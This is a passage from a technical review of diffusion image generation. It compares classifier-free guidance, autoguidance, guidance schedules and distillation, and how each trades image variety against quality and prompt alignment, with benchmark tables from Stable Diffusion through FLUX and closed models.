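| | CFG | 2.23 | 52.3 |
| | Autoguidance | 1.34 | 36.7 |
| EDM2-XXL, 512 pixels | None | 1.91 | 42.8 |
| | CFG | 1.81 | 33.1 |
| | Autoguidance | 1.25 | 24.2 |
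| EDM2-S, 64 pixels | None | 1.58 | 58.5 |
| | CFG | 1.48 | 41.8 |
| | Autoguidance | 1.01 | 31.9 |
| EDM2-S without categories, 512 pixels | None | 11.67 | 209.5 |
| | Autoguidance | 3.86 | 90.4 |

Autoguidance beat CFG on both measures for every model. Better alignment cannot explain the gain in images generated without categories, because those images have no category to match.

The evidence on variety is less direct, because FID responds to both quality and coverage, and Karras and colleagues left precision and recall to future work. They did compare grids of tree frogs, minibuses and mushrooms at $w = 4$. CFG converged on a few typical images, while autoguidance kept much more variety. This scale was deliberately excessive and also caused saturated colors and other artifacts.

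These gains do not contradict Metzer and colleagues' bound, which penalizes any departure from the main model's flawed distribution. In the example with one number, the output at $w = 2$ matches the real pictures exactly but is about 0.009 nats away from the main model's distribution.

### What makes a good guiding model

For EDM2-S, the best guiding model was one size smaller than the main model and had a sixteenth of its training, which gave an FID of 1.34. Reducing only the training gave 1.51 and reducing only the size gave 2.13, so short training matters more. Halving or doubling the best guiding model's training raised FID only to 1.40 or 1.47. Training the guiding model added 3.6% to the compute used to train the main model, or about 11% for EDM2-XXL.

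Some other choices needed careful tuning, such as the length of the running average that EDM2 takes of the network's weights over training. FID rose to 1.53 when Karras and colleagues used the same averaging length for both models. Training the guiding model on less data did not help.

Karras and colleagues also deliberately damaged a good model to see whether the two models need the same kind of flaw. Randomly switching off 5% of the network's units, a technique called dropout, worsened FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and switching off 10% worsened it to 15.00. Guiding the 5% model with the 10% model restored FID to 2.55. When they added noise to the inputs instead, guidance improved FID from 3.96 to 2.56. But when one model had dropout and the other had noisy inputs, guidance did not help at any strength.

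### Does guidance really correct errors?

Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026). If guidance corrected errors, it should make the model's estimate of the clean image more accurate. They added noise to real images and found the opposite for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At the model's published guidance scale of 4.5, CFG increased the squared error at every sampling step, by up to four times. For most models they tested, the estimate was most accurate at $w = 1$ or below.

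Backour and colleagues propose that guidance restores missing variance. A denoiser's estimates are averages, so they vary less than real images do. The researchers calculate the guidance scale at which the guided estimates vary as much as the data. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this scale is 7.44, compared with the published 7.5. Across eleven image, video, audio and motion models, the rank correlation between calculated and published scales was 0.96.

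Backour and colleagues also guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from CommonCanvas, a model trained on Creative Commons images, and then CommonCanvas away from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Guidance in either direction gave better FID and DINOv2 distance than either model alone. If guidance only removed the larger errors of a worse model, just one direction should have helped. Some other pairs of models did not improve in both directions, and the researchers cannot yet explain which pairs do.

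However, *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) reports that guidance reduces errors. It uses Inception embeddings to compare a small ImageNet model's predictions with the exact ones that the training set implies. CFG reduced the gap mainly at high noise, and autoguidance mainly at low noise. The paper measured partly generated images, which may already have drifted away from real data, whereas Backour and colleagues used noisy real images. Both results may be right, because guidance could improve predictions for images that have drifted and worsen them for images that have not.

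The variance explanation also predicts some loss of variety even when guidance doesn't push samples toward a prompt. A given pair of trained models makes similar errors on similar noisy images, so guidance can push neighboring samples toward the same mode. In a simulation with ten clusters, Backour and colleagues kept one pair of models fixed and raised $w$. The samples stayed on real clusters but covered fewer of them. Autoguidance may therefore preserve variety only at moderate values of $w$.

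### Guidance only at middle noise levels

A simpler remedy keeps CFG but switches it off for part of the sampling. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) begins with a one-dimensional example in which the denoisers are exact and the distribution for the prompt has two modes. Guidance at $w = 6$ throughout sampling almost eliminated one mode. Switching guidance off at high noise brought that mode back, but switching it off at low noise made little difference.

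They then searched for the best interval on ImageNet at 512 pixels.

| Model | Best FID, CFG at every step | Best FID, CFG in an interval | Guided steps | $w$ in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.68 | not given | 2.1 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.40 | 6 of 32 | 2.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 75 of 250 | 2.5 |

Limiting guidance to the interval raised recall with little effect on precision, so the improvement came mainly from variety. Reducing guidance gradually toward the ends of the interval gave no further gain. Tests that switched guidance on or off at one step at a time underestimated its harm, which suggests that the harm builds up over several steps.

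Measurements by Backour and colleagues help explain why guidance works best at middle noise levels. They trained a small EDM2 model on 64-pixel ImageNet images and separated the difference between its conditional and unconditional predictions into category information and model error. Above a noise level of about 5, the squared difference was 15 times the model's error and consisted almost entirely of category information. Guidance at those levels worsened FID. Below about 3, the difference was smaller than the model's error, and guidance improved FID by 4% to 10%. This fits Karras and colleagues' view that CFG combines a helpful effect with one that reduces variety, and it suggests that the loss of variety dominates early in sampling, when noise is high. Karras and colleagues found no benefit from limiting autoguidance to an interval of noise levels, and autoguidance lacks this early narrowing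 effect.

On Stable Diffusion XL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the guidance interval by eye. They applied guidance with $w = 16$ only between noise levels 5.42 and 0.28, while sampling starts at 14.6. The images were crisp and kept much of the variety in composition seen at low guidance scales. Lowering the upper limit further made compositions needlessly complicated, so some early guidance seems to help with text prompts. Skipping the unconditional network outside the interval also made sampling over 20% faster.

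### Schedules that change the scale gradually

In *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers*, Wang, Dufour and colleagues (2024) compared schedules that apply the same total guidance but distribute it differently over the sampling steps. In their linear schedule, $w - 1$ rises from zero to twice its value under constant guidance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, rising schedules did better than constant guidance and falling ones did worse. Removing guidance late in sampling worsened FID on this dataset, although Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that late guidance hardly mattered. Both studies found that strong guidance early in sampling is harmful.

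For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wang and colleagues report that rising schedules lowered FID by 2.71, or 17%, compared with constant guidance at the default scale. To test per-prompt diversity directly, they also generated ten pictures per prompt and measured how much the DINOv2 embeddings varied. At a given CLIP score, rising schedules produced more varied pictures. In a user study, people compared sets of nine pictures, so they could see repetition. About 80% found the sets made with rising schedules more diverse, and over 60% found them more realistic and closer to the prompt. Tuning the shape of the schedule improved the results further, but the best shape for one model did not carry over to others.

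Backour and colleagues tested guidance schedules on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Precision and recall in the table come from DINOv2 embeddings, and the ratings are Elo scores. The interval and linear schedules start from the published guidance scale of 4.5.

| Guidance | Average $w$ | FID | Precision | Recall | CLIP score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 4.14 | 4.14 | 20.2 | 0.748 | 0.570 | 0.271 | 1048 |
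| Constant, 2.4 | 2.4 | 15.6 | 0.722 | not given | 0.268 | 985 |
| Interval | 4.02 | 15.8 | 0.734 | 0.588 | 0.269 | 992 |
| Linear rise | 3.28 | 13.9 | 0.733 | 0.621 | 0.267 | 959 |
| Variance-matched schedule | 7.82 | 20.1 | 0.765 | 0.578 | 0.275 | 1088 |

The interval and linear schedules gave higher recall than a constant guidance scale of 4.14, but slightly lower precision and alignment. The interval schedule's results are close to those of a constant scale of 2.4, so much of the schedule's advantage on this model may come from weaker guidance overall. The linear schedule had a clearly lower FID than constant guidance with a similar CLIP score.

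Raters nevertheless preferred constant guidance at 4.14 to the linear schedule by 89 rating points, which means they would choose it about 63% of the time. They saw only one image per setting, so they could not reward variety, as raters in Wang and colleagues' study could. The highest-rated option was Backour and colleagues' own schedule, which calculates $w$ at each noise level from the missing variance. It had better precision, alignment and FID than constant guidance at 4.14, with similar recall. The study was informal, with 1,458 votes from 41 people, and the uncertainty on each rating is about 35 to 45 points.

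### Removing oversaturation

Intervals and schedules can still produce garish colors at very high guidance scales. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) addresses this problem with adaptive projected guidance. The method treats the estimate of the clean image as a list of numbers and splits CFG's change to it into two parts. The parallel part multiplies every number by the same factor, which raises contrast and saturation. The orthogonal part changes the numbers relative to each other and produces most of the quality improvement.

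Suppose a model estimates the two pixels of an image as (0.6, 0.3) with the prompt and (0.3, 0.4) without it. The difference, (0.3, −0.1), is the sum of a part parallel to the estimate with the prompt, (0.2, 0.1), and an orthogonal part, (0.1, −0.2). At $w = 4$, CFG adds three times the full difference to the estimate with the prompt and gives (1.5, 0), so the first pixel exceeds the limit of 1. Adding three times the orthogonal part alone gives (0.9, −0.3).

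The full method removes most or all of the parallel part, caps the size of each change, and subtracts some of the changes made in earlier steps. It adds almost no computing time.

| Model and scale | Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, $w = 4$ | CFG | 10.4 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| | Projected | 6.5 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2, $w = 4$ | CFG | 19.1 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
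| | Projected | 9.3 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, $w = 10$ | CFG | 27.5 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| | Projected | 22.2 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, $w = 15$ | CFG | 26.3 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| | Projected | 25.4 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Saturation fell for every model, but the gain in recall ranged from 0.21 on DiT-XL/2 to only 0.01 on Stable Diffusion XL. Tests on EDM2-S show that the color and variety gains have different sources. Removing the projection raised saturation from 0.33 to 0.37 but hardly changed recall. Recall fell from 0.62 to 0.56 without the cap on how far guidance can move a picture, so the added variety comes largely from that cap.

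Autoguidance can also oversaturate colors. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports this at scales above about 2, with the parallel part making up 50% to 60% of the size of the change. A projected version of autoguidance tolerated scales of 2.5 to 3.

### Weak models for text-to-image generation

Karras and colleagues tried autoguidance with text prompts on Stability AI's DeepFloyd IF. They used a medium-sized version to guide the extra-large one, but only in the stage that makes the initial small picture. For prompts such as a blue jay standing on a basket of macarons, autoguidance improved the picture and kept more of its original style and complexity than CFG did. Mixing the two methods gave results in between. The evidence is only a few example pictures. Karras and colleagues had no earlier snapshot of the model, which their ImageNet results suggest would have been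 a better guide.

Developers of large models rarely release such snapshots, and *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes them as often impractical to obtain. Many later methods therefore weaken the main model itself during sampling. *Stochastic Self-Guidance* uses random parts of the network, *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) turns on dropout, and *Guidance Matters* (2026) blanks out half of the words or word pieces in the prompt. Such substitutes may not have the same flaws as the main model. Karras and colleagues found that artificially degraded copies of EDM2 did not work as guides at all.

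Even with a suitable family of models, the guide needs tuning. *Semantics Lead the Way* (2025) used autoguidance as its main method for ImageNet and searched for a guide for each model size. *Latent Forcing* (2026) searched over four guiding networks and many training checkpoints, and found that the guide's size was critical. Autoguidance worked well for the paper's new model but did not beat CFG on the two older models used for comparison.

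Autoguidance may also fail when the main model has not learned the prompts well enough. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* shows this with two-dimensional synthetic data. With 4 classes and a well-trained model, CFG lost the thinner parts of each class, while autoguidance kept them. With 24 classes and too little training, autoguidance left some samples outside their classes or in the wrong ones, while CFG moved them back into the right classes. Text prompts are far more numerous and specific than ImageNet categories, which may be why CFG remains the standard for text-to-image models.

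The same paper's sampler combines the two kinds of guidance. It uses CFG at high noise, to determine what the picture shows, and skip-layer guidance at low noise. Skip-layer guidance gets its weak prediction by leaving out some of the main network's layers. These are the scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,000 COCO captions.

| Guidance | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 4.98 |
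| CFG | 29.2 | 5.28 |
| CFG in an interval | 29.1 | 5.33 |
| Skip-layer guidance | 27.3 | 5.71 |
| CFG, then skip-layer guidance | 29.7 | 5.72 |

Skip-layer guidance alone made attractive pictures but scored lower than CFG on HPSv2.1, which takes the prompt into account. Combining the two gave the best scores for both attractiveness and HPSv2.1. Both scores rate one image at a time, so they don't measure variety.

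Weakened copies can also improve alignment. *Images Talk Back* (2026) tested several as guides for FLUX.1-dev, without CFG, using GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear as described. The score rose from 0.36 without guidance to 0.55 with smoothed energy guidance, which blurs the network's attention. With random parts of the network as the guide, the score reached 0.50 at $w = 2$ and fell to 0.43 at $w = 3.5$. GenEval does not measure variety either, so the best evidence that better guidance can preserve per-prompt diversity in large text-to-image models comes from Wang and colleagues' rising schedules, not from weak-model guidance.

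## Successive open models compared, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX

Guidance trades variety against fidelity within a single model, but a better model can improve both, as longer training did for Dhariwal and Nichol's ImageNet model. In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues at Meta (2024) found that newer text-to-image models mostly do not beat older ones on both variety and quality. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, and SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of XL.

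### The settings and measures

Astolfi and colleagues ran each model at guidance scales from 1.01 to 12.5, except SDXL-Turbo, which has no such setting. They also tried keeping only the images with the highest CLIPScores. For the per-prompt measures, they generated ten images for each of 5,000 COCO captions.

To score alignment, a language model turned each caption into questions, such as "Is there a dog?" and "Is the dog holding a frisbee?", and a second model answered them from the image. DreamSim measured diversity as the dissimilarity between images from the same prompt, and realism as each image's similarity to the closest real photograph for the caption.

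This realism measure is partly tied to diversity because COCO pairs each caption with one photograph, and images that resemble the same photograph must also resemble each other. If two images each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the photograph, their similarity to each other is at least 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.81. Astolfi and colleagues therefore also generated one image for each of 30,000 captions and calculated precision and recall, which avoid this problem but measure overall diversity.

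They plotted every combination of model and settings as a point and drew the Pareto front for each pair of measures. Suppose setting A scores 0.80 for alignment and 0.50 for diversity, B scores 0.90 and 0.40, and C scores 0.85 and 0.35. C is not on the front because B beats it on both measures. A and B are both on the front because A is more diverse and B is better aligned. A new model that only adds points further along the front offers a different compromise. To improve on the older models, it has to beat at least one point on their front on both measures.

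### Newer models follow prompts better but vary less

Stable Diffusion XL had the best alignment, with at least 95% of questions answered correctly at its best settings. Version 1.5 had the highest per-prompt diversity, and version 2.1 had the highest recall. These two older models made up the middle of the Pareto front between alignment and diversity. In the example pictures of a dog with a frisbee, colors and backgrounds varied less as the images got better, but the settings that produced the most variety tended to give noisy images that sometimes had little to do with the prompt.

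Realism and alignment generally rose together, and SDXL and SDXL-Turbo dominated the Pareto front for these two measures. SDXL had the highest realism according to DreamSim but was far from the front on precision and recall, probably because its images were smooth and the Inception embeddings used to compute those metrics are sensitive to fine texture. SDXL-Turbo had the highest precision, but it was only slightly higher than version 2.1's, and its recall was much lower. Astolfi and colleagues attribute the lower recall to how SDXL-Turbo's developers trained it to generate images in fewer steps.

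Raising the guidance scale from 1.01 to 3 gave the largest gains in alignment. Beyond 7.5, diversity usually kept falling, while realism mostly stopped improving and eventually fell for several models. Any benefit from going past that point was therefore mostly limited to better alignment.

The study also included models that take an image as input. One of them, PerCo, compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It had the highest recall of these models and the lowest per-prompt diversity, because its reconstructions cover the real photographs well, but those made from the same photograph all look alike.

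### Keeping only the best images

When Astolfi and colleagues kept only the images with the highest CLIPScores, alignment and realism rose and diversity fell, but all three changed less than they did with guidance. Models with poor alignment gained the most.

The perception cost from Metzer and colleagues' theory helps explain why filtering is gentler than guidance. Keeping the top tenth of a very large batch makes each surviving image ten times as probable as before, which puts the output log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the model's own distribution. Keeping the top half moves it only 0.69 nats. Guidance at $w = 3$ moved DiT-XL/2's zebra pictures by at least 10.1 nats, though the comparison is rough because that is a different model. Filtering also takes a lot of computation, since keeping one image in ten means generating ten times as many.

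### Six world regions

GeoDE is a collection of photographs of everyday objects from Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. Astolfi and colleagues paired 27 objects, such as chairs, with each of the six regions to make 162 prompts, and generated 180 images per prompt. They measured alignment only by whether the object appeared.

Africa and West Asia had the worst trade-offs between realism and diversity. Differences between regions grew as settings traded more diversity for realism, and the example images became more stereotypical. Favoring realism may therefore serve some regions much better than others.

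Newer models reduced the regional differences in alignment but increased those in realism. Stable Diffusion XL brought Africa closer to Europe and the Americas in alignment and diversity, but SDXL-Turbo lost that improvement. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, was on nearly every region's Pareto front. According to the paper's abstract, it tends to beat newer models on all axes, but SDXL-Turbo had the highest alignment. Realism in this test means resemblance to GeoDE's photographs, so a model that makes ordinary objects look glossy may score poorly even if people like its pictures.

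### Measurements on later models

*OneIG-Bench* (2025) is the broadest later comparison. It uses questions about the image to score alignment and DreamSim distance to score diversity, much as Astolfi and colleagues did. Its prompts differ, with about 1,100 drawn largely from real users. The Qwen-Image scores come from *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which uses the same benchmark. The last five models in the table are closed.

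| Model | Alignment | Diversity | Diversity, under 30 words | Diversity, over 60 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.565 | 0.429 | 0.481 | 0.403 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.688 | 0.296 | 0.337 | 0.278 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.809 | 0.225 | 0.267 | 0.206 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.786 | 0.238 | 0.302 | 0.199 |
| SANA-1.5 (4.8 billion parameters) | 0.765 | 0.216 | 0.264 | 0.191 |
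| Qwen-Image | 0.882 | 0.197 | not given | not given |
| Imagen 3 | 0.843 | 0.188 | 0.246 | 0.153 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.857 | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.149 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.818 | 0.277 | 0.342 | 0.227 |
| Kolors 2.0 | 0.820 | 0.300 | 0.359 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4o | 0.851 | 0.151 | 0.177 | 0.134 |

Within the Stable Diffusion family, prompt alignment rises and diversity falls with each generation. *OneIG-Bench* attributes much of version 1.5's high diversity score to images that do not follow the prompt, so some of that early diversity is of little use. Among the well-aligned models, the trade-off is less consistent. Kolors 2.0 is twice as varied as GPT-4o with only slightly lower alignment, and Imagen 4 scores higher than Imagen 3 on both measures. The benchmark has no general score for fidelity, so it cannot show whether Kolors 2.0's greater diversity comes with lower image quality.

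Results for closed models also depend on more than the image model. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) notes that commercial systems often have a language model expand the user's prompt before the image model runs. This adds variety if the expansion differs each time, but reduces it if the language model always adds the same details.

*GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measures variety in a way that makes bad images less likely to count. It covers 100 everyday concepts and about four attributes of each, such as the shape of a cookie. GPT-4o identifies the attribute in each image, and images without the concept are discarded. The score is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, so it is 0 if all cookies have the same shape and 1 if every shape is equally common. With two possible shapes, a split of 90 to 10 would score 0.47.

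For single prompts, the average diversity score fell from 0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 0.51 for 2.1, 0.46 for XL, 0.34 for the 2-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3, and 0.32 for FLUX.1-dev. Missing objects therefore don't fully explain the decline since the early models. Every time FLUX.1-dev drew "a princess at a children's party", she was white and wore a dress and tiara. A perfect score is not the right target, though, because some things vary little in real life too, such as the shape of cookies, which are mostly round.

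A model that produces little variety by default may still be able to produce it on request. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on 30 kinds of object. For a prompt like "a table in a living room", a second model estimated how well each image fitted "a wooden table", "a glass table" and so on. The default-variety score is 1 minus the average imbalance between such attributes. The request score uses prompts that name an attribute, and measures how much better the images fit that attribute than the others. The internal model in the table is Meta's and has 1.9 billion parameters.

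| Model | Guidance scale | Default variety | Variety on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 7.5 | 0.785 | 0.326 |
| Internal model | 2 | 0.839 | 0.261 |
| Internal model | 5 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| Internal model | 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |

The newer models produce less varied images by default but follow prompts better. For instance, they usually draw wooden tables and passenger planes, but can draw glass tables and military planes when prompted to. This is an improvement for users who know what they want, but helps less when users want ideas from the model.

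Guidance affects variety as much as the choice of model does. Raising the internal model's guidance scale from 2 to 7.5 lowered default variety by 0.037, more than the difference of 0.030 between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev. Using the same scale for every model does not make the comparison fair, because the recommended scales differ.

Not every study finds a decline. In the human evaluation by Albuquerque and colleagues, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 were more varied than the other three models or statistically tied with them, while Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not beat any model. But the study included no model as old as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and raters judged one attribute at a time, so a model could be rated as varied for changing the color of an apple even if it repeated the composition.

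There seem to be no comparable measurements for the newest closed models. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) had professionals rate 18 models, with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 first and Google's Nano Banana 2.0 second, but none of its five criteria is variety across seeds. VIF-Bench measured variety for two closed models, but only on tasks that combine reference images. *Trade-offs in Image Generation* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) scores 14 models for "diversity", but uses the term to mean the ability to handle specialized knowledge and ambiguous prompts.

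### Why newer models might vary less

Successive models differ in their training data, captions, size, text encoders and final tuning, often all at once. Astolfi and colleagues could not separate the effect of the data because most developers do not disclose how they filter it.

Filtering is nevertheless a plausible cause, because keeping only images with high aesthetic scores narrows what a model can learn from. Teotia and colleagues trained a version of their internal model on CC12M, a public collection of 12 million captioned images, and found a correlation of 0.85 between attribute scores for the training images and for the model's output. Some attributes didn't fit the pattern. Flying birds, for example, were fairly common in the training images but rare in the output. Adding more varied images may therefore not always be enough.

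Rassin and colleagues blame low diversity partly on training captions that leave out attributes, such as the shape of a round cookie labeled "a cookie". Suppose 70 of 100 training photographs show round cookies and 30 show star-shaped ones. If every caption says only "a cookie", an accurate model given that prompt will draw stars 30% of the time. But if people mention the shape only when it is unusual, all the photographs captioned "a cookie" show round ones, and the model learns to draw stars only when asked.

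Larger models also tend to produce less varied images. Across the 12 models that Rassin and colleagues tested, the correlation between size and diversity was −0.7. The three sizes of DeepFloyd IF give a fairer comparison because they belong to one family, and their diversity score fell only from 0.49 to 0.46 as size increased. Stable Diffusion 3, with 2 billion parameters, scored about as low as FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion, so size cannot explain most of the decline in diversity.

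The evidence on text encoders is about alignment with the prompt. *OneIG-Bench* found that models with large language models as encoders lost less alignment on long prompts. Fewer errors in interpreting prompts would remove some accidental variety, but none of these studies changed only the encoder and measured the effect on variety. They also don't isolate the effect of tuning on human preferences or attractive images, which many recent models have also had.

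### How much depends on the prompt

Developers now commonly train on long captions written by a vision-language model, while users often type a few words. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025), in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, argue that going from detailed captions to general prompts is harder than the reverse. If black and white cats are equally common, the score for "cat" is

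$$\nabla\log p(x|\text{cat}) = \sum_i \frac{p(x|c_i)}{\sum_j p(x|c_j)}\,\nabla\log p(x|c_i)$$

where $c_1$ is "black cat" and $c_2$ is "white cat". A model trained only on the detailed prompts learns the two scores on the right but not the weights in front of them.

In the one-pixel example, let black cats have the value −3 and white cats 3. At noise level 1, a pixel at 2 has a score of 1 for "white cat" and −5 for "black cat". The correct weights put almost all the weight on the white-cat score, so the pixel moves up toward 3. A plain average of the two scores is −2, which moves the pixel down toward 0. Pixels that start near −3 also move toward 0, so the results are similar to each other and match neither kind of cat.

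Zhang and colleagues saw this in a small diffusion model trained on four clusters of points, one for each combination of color and animal. They trained it on the detailed prompts and then prompted it with "cat". The real cats had a Vendi score of 1.82, while the model's had 1.43 at $w = 1$ and 1.03 at $w = 3$. At $w = 3$, nearly all of the model's samples fell between the two cat clusters. A model trained on general prompts and then prompted with "black dog" instead produced samples that were somewhat too varied. Large models are trained on captions of many lengths and are unlikely to average this crudely, but short prompts may still be less common in their training data than long ones.

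To compare the variety of text-to-image models' output with that of real photographs, Zhang and colleagues rewrote captions at several levels of detail and matched each one with at least 20 photographs. With ordinary guidance, images generated from CC12M captions varied less than the photographs, and the gap was slightly larger for shorter prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had better aesthetic scores and prompt alignment than version 1.5, but version 1.5 produced more varied images, which were also closer to the real photographs as measured by a version of FID that uses DINOv2 embeddings.

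More detailed prompts produced less varied images in every model. Some of this is what the user asked for, since a prompt that specifies the lighting and camera angle leaves fewer options open. For most of the Stable Diffusion models, diversity leveled off at about 30 words, but alignment kept falling, so the models may have stopped following the extra details. *OneIG-Bench* shows a similar pattern. FLUX.1-dev's diversity drops from 0.302 for prompts under 30 words to 0.194 for those between 30 and 60, then stays about the same for longer ones. This drop is larger than the difference between most of the recent models, so a ranking can depend on which prompts the benchmark uses. Prompt length does not explain the lead of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which varies more on long prompts than any of the newer models in the table on short ones.

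*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) found that image variety continues to fall as prompts get much longer. The researchers used a language model to write prompts of 250 to 450 words, then compared each full prompt with its first sentence and its first three sentences. Variety fell with each increase in length for all the models they tested. Because the shorter prompts were parts of the longer ones, this is a cleaner test than comparing unrelated prompts.

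Adding details to a prompt also reduced variety in attributes the prompt did not specify. When a prompt for FLUX.1-Krea-Dev, a variant of FLUX.1, specified soft daylight and a silk gown, the hairstyles and backgrounds became more alike too. Real photographs of silk gowns probably also show less varied hairstyles than photographs of people in general, so not all of the lost variety is a fault.

On the full prompts, the models with better alignment mostly produced less varied images. Alignment is the average probability, in percent, that a vision-language model answers yes to questions about whether the image matches the prompt. The Vendi scores measure variety using DINOv3 embeddings.

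| Model | Alignment | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 76.2 | 1.92 |
| CogView4 | 80.4 | 1.50 |
| FLUX.1-Krea-Dev | 83.9 | 1.71 |
| Qwen-Image | 86.6 | 1.32 |

Changing the prompt can restore variety. Zhang and colleagues had a language model expand each short caption into many different ones of up to 30 words and generated an image from each. With the shortest captions, the images became more varied than the real photographs, and their aesthetic scores rose. Alignment with the original caption fell, and so did precision, because the language model added details that the matching photographs did not have. Combining expansion with adaptive projected guidance gave some of the best compromises.

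Expanding a prompt works much less well when the prompt is already long. Ruan and colleagues found that, for Qwen-Image, expansion raised the Vendi score from 1.32 to 4.09 but cut alignment from 86.6 to 42.4. Their method, which makes small random changes to the prompt's embedding for each image, raised the Vendi score to 1.49 and lowered alignment only to 84.8.

Extra text can also reduce variety. BAGEL, an open model that handles both text and images, can reason about a prompt in writing before generating an image. In *OneIG-Bench*, this reasoning raised its alignment from 0.769 to 0.793 but lowered diversity on short prompts from 0.344 to 0.244. Diversity hardly changed on prompts over 60 words. Diversity on short prompts probably fell because BAGEL fills in the missing details in much the same way each time, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked for a different expansion for every image.

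## Few-step models: speed at the cost of variety

A diffusion model runs its network dozens of times for each picture. Distillation trains a second model, the student, to produce in one to four steps what the original model, the teacher, produces in dozens. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) found that Stable Diffusion XL took 9.22 seconds to make a picture in 50 steps, while a distilled version took 0.64 seconds in four. The student's pictures often look as good as the teacher's, but they vary less from seed to seed.

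Running the teacher for only a few steps does not work, because its early estimates are averages. In the one-pixel example, they start near 0, midway between −3 and 3. The teacher reaches one of these values through many small corrections, while the student has to reach it in only a few steps.

Some methods train the student to follow the teacher's path in larger steps, so that each seed should still lead to the same picture. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* that this often works poorly for large models at very low step counts. Many developers therefore require only that the student's pictures, taken together, resemble the teacher's pictures or real ones, which doesn't tie a seed to a particular picture.

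### Two objectives that allow missing modes

Distribution matching distillation (DMD) tries to minimize the reverse KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's. Each training step runs as follows.

1. The student turns random noise into a picture $x$, and the training code adds fresh noise to it, which gives $z$.
2. The teacher provides the score of its own noisy pictures at $z$.
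3. An auxiliary network, which keeps training on the student's latest pictures, provides the score of the student's noisy pictures at $z$.
4. The student's weights change so that $x$ moves in the direction

$$s_{\text{teacher}}(z) - s_{\text{student}}(z)$$

Each correction moves the student's picture toward what is more common in the teacher's output than in the student's. But these corrections apply only to pictures that the student already makes. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, attributes mode collapse to this limit, since the loss cannot restore a mode that the student never produces.

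Suppose the student returns 3 for every seed in the one-pixel example. At noise level 1, the teacher and the auxiliary network both estimate 3 for a noisy pixel near 3, so the student gets no correction. At noise level 10, the teacher estimates 0.27 for a pixel at 3, while the auxiliary network still estimates 3. The estimates now differ because the student never produces −3. But the correction points toward 0, where there are no real pictures, and the comparisons at low noise push the output back to 3. Because all seeds produce the same picture, they also get the same average correction, so training cannot send some of them to −3.

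Adversarial training uses a second network, the discriminator, as GANs do. If $D(x)$ is high for pictures that look real, a common version of the two losses is

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\max(0,\,1-D(x)) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}\max(0,\,1+D(x)) \qquad L_{\text{student}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}\,D(x)$$

The student's loss averages scores for individual pictures, so it favors repeating pictures that score well, as an average aesthetic score does. The discriminator limits this repetition because it can learn to recognize pictures the student makes too often. But real pictures of a pose the student never produces affect only the discriminator's loss, so the student gets no direct signal to produce that pose.

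An adversarial loss can help or harm variety, depending on what it is added to. SDXL-Turbo combines adversarial training with a loss based on the teacher's predictions, and it had high precision but low recall in Astolfi and colleagues' comparison. DMD2, an improved version of DMD, also adds a discriminator. The discriminator brings real pictures into training, and *Data-Forcing Distillation* credits this with partly compensating for DMD's loss of modes.

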